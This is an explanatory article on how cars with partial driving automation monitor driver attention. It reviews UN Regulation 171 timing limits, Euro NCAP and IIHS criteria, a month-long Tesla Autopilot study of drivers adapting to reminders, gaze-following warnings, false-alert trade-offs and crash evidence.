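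If the driver doesn't respond to the first warning, the car usually adds sound or vibration, because someone looking at a phone won't see an icon on the dashboard. Manufacturers tend to start gently to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. Some cars eventually slow down, often while still steering to stay in their lane. They may also impose a lockout, which stops the driver from using the automation for a set time or the rest of the trip.

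### How long may a driver look away?

*UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) sets the minimum requirements for Level 2 systems in countries that apply it. The table shows the latest each response may begin if the driver looks away and never looks back, and how far a car travels in that time at 130 km/h.

| Time since looking away | Required response | Distance travelled |
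|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Instruction to take control | 469 m |
| 18 s | Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 650 m |

The regulation also limits how long drivers can keep their hands off the wheel. The car must prompt the driver to hold it again after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. This is much stricter than the older UN rule on steering systems. *Gaze-contingent interfaces* (Addi, 2022) reports that the older rule let drivers take their hands off for 15 seconds before a silent warning appeared, and for another 30 seconds before the car added a sound.

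Under the 2024 text of the regulation, a driver must look at the road for at least 0.2 seconds to count as paying attention again. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced back for 0.2 seconds would be looking away 96 percent of the time without ever reaching the five-second limit. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, but largely leaves the method to them.

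The first set of amendments, which became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), closes part of this gap. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) requires an immediate new request if a driver responds to one and then looks away again for at least one of the next two seconds. But the amendments also let manufacturers drop the hands-on requests on motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour, so the car has to rely more on the driver's gaze.

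Euro NCAP's limits are tighter, but they are conditions for earning points rather than legal requirements. A car has to detect when a single look away from the road reaches a limit, which the manufacturer sets between three and four seconds. It also has to detect repeated glances away that add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period, although Euro NCAP accepts other ways of detecting these. Driver monitoring is worth 25 points under the 2026 protocol. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts were previously worth two.

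The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has rated the safeguards on partial automation since 2024. To earn the top rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly and slow the car if the driver does not respond. The IIHS rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor and none good. It thus treats watching the road and being ready to steer as separate requirements, whereas the amended UN rules accept gaze on the road instead of hands on the wheel on motorways.

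All of these limits on looking away are longer than the two-second glance limit in the US guidelines for in-car devices. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, an article from a European road safety group, cites a 2006 study in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A drifting car can also reach the lane line before any of the timers run out. Reminders can shorten the longest glances, but they cannot make a driver notice every silent steering failure in time.

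Regulators also have to decide which glances count as looking away. The UN regulation includes glances at the instrument panel, even if the driver is checking that the automation is on. A May 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would accept looks at the dashboard for up to three seconds.

### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues give the most detailed account of how drivers respond to reminders over time. In their month-long study, 14 newcomers, 12 of them men, drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Autopilot monitored their attention through steering torque and did not use the car's driver-facing camera for monitoring at the time.

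The warning began with a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, the car sounded one tone, then two, and then a continuous tone as it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The car sometimes skipped a stage. The researchers coded video of the drivers' eyes, hands and activities from ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after.

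The drivers received 3,858 warnings in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. Of these warnings, 98 percent ended at the silent first stage. The table shows the estimated rates per 1,000 miles and the number of lockouts.

| Week | Warnings that stayed at the first stage | Warnings that escalated | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
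| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, first-stage warnings became 26 percent more frequent and escalated warnings 64 percent less frequent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the warning sequence and found "windows of opportunity" to do other things. Drivers let the first warning come more often but responded before the warnings became unpleasant. This fits the researchers' earlier finding that many regular users consider the reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much worse.

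The evidence that drivers responded faster is mixed. First-stage warnings lasted 3.45 seconds on average in the first week and 3.08 in the fourth. But among drivers whose hands were off the wheel when the warning began, the time to put a hand back stayed about the same (2.77 and 2.81 seconds). Drivers may have become quicker at ending warnings in other ways, such as turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. The clearest change was that drivers who let go of the wheel again after a warning did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

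The lockouts are weak evidence about the typical driver, because one person had 12 of the 16. Three of the four people who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip. They may have missed or misunderstood the message.

### Did drivers look at the road less?

Around first-stage warnings, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share spent on other activities, such as using a phone, also rose by 9 points. But the share spent looking at the car's central display, which the researchers counted separately, fell by 8 points, so time spent looking at the road, mirrors and windows seems to have fallen by only about one point.

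Drivers mostly replaced looks at the display with looks elsewhere in the car. This could still make them worse at supervising Autopilot, because the Model 3's display shows the speed and whether Autopilot is on. But some of the earlier looks may have been at music or maps, or the result of unfamiliarity with the car. The video covers only the seconds around warnings, and about a third of the first-stage recordings had no usable gaze data, for reasons such as darkness or sunglasses. The study therefore cannot show whether drivers looked away more over a whole trip.

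The warnings drew drivers' eyes off the road. Drivers spent 77 percent of their time looking at the road, mirrors and windows in the ten seconds before a first-stage warning, 56 percent during it and 74 percent afterwards. The drop during a three-second warning amounts to about 0.6 seconds. Drivers spent most of that time looking at the display, where the message appeared. Takeover requests had a similar effect on drivers using Super Cruise.

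Every driver received reminders, so we don't know how drivers would have behaved without them. They might have looked away even more, in which case the reminders helped despite the trend. Drivers were also getting used to a new car, which could have changed their behaviour over the same weeks.

### Monitoring hands or eyes

In 52 percent of the first-stage cases where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel before the warning began. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences they could code. These drivers were touching the wheel but not moving it enough for Autopilot's torque sensor to distinguish them from drivers who had let go.

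Hand position is also a poor indicator of where drivers are looking. Mueller and colleagues found that warnings were less likely to escalate when drivers kept two hands on the wheel and more likely to escalate when they were doing other activities. Where drivers looked had no clear relationship with escalation. The analysis included only 30 escalated warnings, so it could have missed a moderate relationship, but we would not expect a torque sensor to respond to gaze.

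Drivers using Super Cruise, which monitors the face with a camera, directed about 80 percent of their glances at the road before a takeover request. That is close to the 77 percent in the Teslas, but the comparison cannot show that the two kinds of monitoring work equally well. Super Cruise issued takeover requests because of the road or a system limit, while Autopilot's warnings followed a period without steering, and the cars and drivers also differed. A fairer test would use one car with both sensors, randomly assign each driver to reminders triggered by one of them, and compare long glances over whole trips.

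Cameras that track gaze have an advantage over steering-wheel torque sensors, even with drivers who try to get around them. People can learn when a reminder will come after fairly brief experience, according to research by Atwood and colleagues that Mueller and colleagues cite. A driver who has learned a torque sensor's timing can nudge the wheel without looking up, but a driver who has learned a camera's timing must at least glance at the road before the reminder is due, which limits the gaps between looks. The glance may still be too short to take in the traffic, and a driver who waits for the timer is looking up when the reminder is due, not when the road requires it.

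The 2025 UN amendments require manufacturers to prevent one such trick, tapping the wheel without holding it. Mueller and colleagues suggest warning sooner and escalating faster when a driver has recently received many reminders. This would make it harder to exploit a fixed timer, although they have not tested it. A gaze timer still cannot detect when a driver watches a hazard but expects the car to deal with it. UNECE acknowledges that current systems cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road.

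### Showing the warning where the driver is looking

Addi's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology tested a way to make drivers notice a visual warning sooner. Sixteen Mercedes-Benz employees sat in a stationary model of a car cabin, with a video of motorway driving in front of them. They did memory tasks on the central screen and had to touch the steering wheel whenever a message to do so appeared. In one condition, the message always appeared on the instrument panel behind the wheel. In the other, eye trackers determined which screen the person was looking at, and the message appeared there.

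The average time to notice the message fell from 1.60 to 0.33 seconds. Accuracy on one memory task, in which people compared each letter with the one before, dropped from 82 to about 70 percent. The message covered part of the screen and blurred the rest, which interrupted the task. Performance on a second task, which combined arithmetic with remembering letters, did not change significantly. In a real car, interrupting a distracting task could be an advantage.

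The averages leave out cases where people touched the wheel before looking at the message, which happened 30 percent of the time with the fixed position and 18 percent with the moving one. People presumably saw these messages in their peripheral vision, so the fixed position may have worked somewhat better than its 1.60-second average suggests.

More importantly, the experiment measured how soon people noticed a request to put their hands on the wheel, which they could do without looking at the road. Addi also describes a driving simulation by Pomarjanschi and colleagues in which cues guided people's eyes towards hazards they had not looked at. People noticed hazards 23 percent sooner and had fewer collisions. These cues address looking away more directly, but they work only if the car has detected the hazard, so they are of little use when the car misses one and the driver most needs to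 see it.

A message that follows the driver's gaze could still be a useful first step. Under the UN regulation, a request to look at the road must include sound, vibration or another signal unless the car can ensure that the driver has seen the visual message. Addi's design might meet that condition, so its message could direct the driver's eyes to the road without a sound.

### False alerts and missed inattention

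A monitor that warns after shorter glances away from the road will catch more lapses but also interrupt more drivers who are paying attention. DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020), in *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle*, describe this as a trade-off between recall, the share of real lapses the monitor detects, and precision, the share of its alerts that are justified.

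Suppose a driver looks away 210 times in an hour, and ten of these glances are real lapses. The table compares two imaginary settings.

| Setting | Lapses detected | False alerts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 of 10 | 10 of 200 | 90% | 47% |
| Lenient | 6 of 10 | 2 of 200 | 60% | 75% |

The strict setting wrongly flags only 5 percent of harmless glances, but more than half of its alerts are false. It still looks better than the lenient setting if a lapse could be fatal and a false alert is a minor nuisance. But if the false alerts led the driver to ignore one alert in three, the strict setting would correct only six lapses, the same number as the lenient setting would if the driver ignored no alerts.

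DiMatteo and colleagues argue that designers can accept many false alerts if the warning stays effective when repeated, which they say is possible for aircraft pilots. But in the drone simulation by Wickens and colleagues, frequent false alarms slowed the pilots' responses. Reminders in a car may be easier to obey, because the driver only has to look up, but the drivers studied by Mueller and colleagues kept triggering them more often.

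Euro NCAP partly avoids the trade-off by rewarding cars that respond to a distracted driver without a distraction warning. When a driver has looked away for up to a second, the car can prepare to give its collision warning or brake automatically at least 200 milliseconds earlier than for an attentive driver. At 130 kilometres an hour, it covers about seven metres in those 200 milliseconds. Wrongly judging a driver to be distracted does little harm because the driver will usually notice nothing. For long looks at the mirrors or instruments, Euro NCAP gives points only for this kind of response, not for a distraction warning.

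Manufacturers also have a reason not to make the warnings too irritating, because Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets the organisation withhold points if a road test reveals serious problems with driver acceptance. The procedure also permits manufacturers to let drivers suppress distraction warnings after acknowledging the first, as long as the car still adjusts its emergency systems. This could keep annoyed drivers from switching monitoring off, but the drivers who most need the warnings may be the quickest to silence them.

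### Do reminders prevent crashes?

DiMatteo and colleagues describe two fatal crashes, based on preliminary reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the person supervising it was looking down, which a camera could have detected. In 2019, a Tesla hit a lorry's trailer ten seconds after the driver switched on Autopilot. The driver's hands were not on the wheel, but a 15-second hands-off timer would not have run out. The current UN limit of five seconds could have produced a warning, although the driver might not have reacted in time.

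In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add alerts and controls to Autopilot, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that the existing ones might not prevent misuse. NHTSA began investigating the remedy in April 2024, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. To judge whether the update prevented any crashes, investigators would need to compare crash rates per mile on Autopilot before and after it, on similar roads.

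Mueller and colleagues did not study crashes, and their sample of 12,161 miles was far too small to do so. If a car with the automation on crashed once every 500,000 miles, we would expect 0.02 crashes over that distance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction in crashes, researchers would need about 74 million miles with the reminders and the same distance without them. Manufacturers have fleets large enough to cover that distance and can change the timing of reminders by software update. They could randomly assign cars to two settings within the legal limits and compare their crash rates.

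Regulators have asked for evidence too. In January 2026, a UN working group discussed a second set of amendments, which extends hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. According to the meeting record reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that the amendments were meant to cover new uses, not to correct safety problems. The working group's chair said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway supported the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that the other changes would bring these systems too close to full automated driving. The UN committee adopted the amendments in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.
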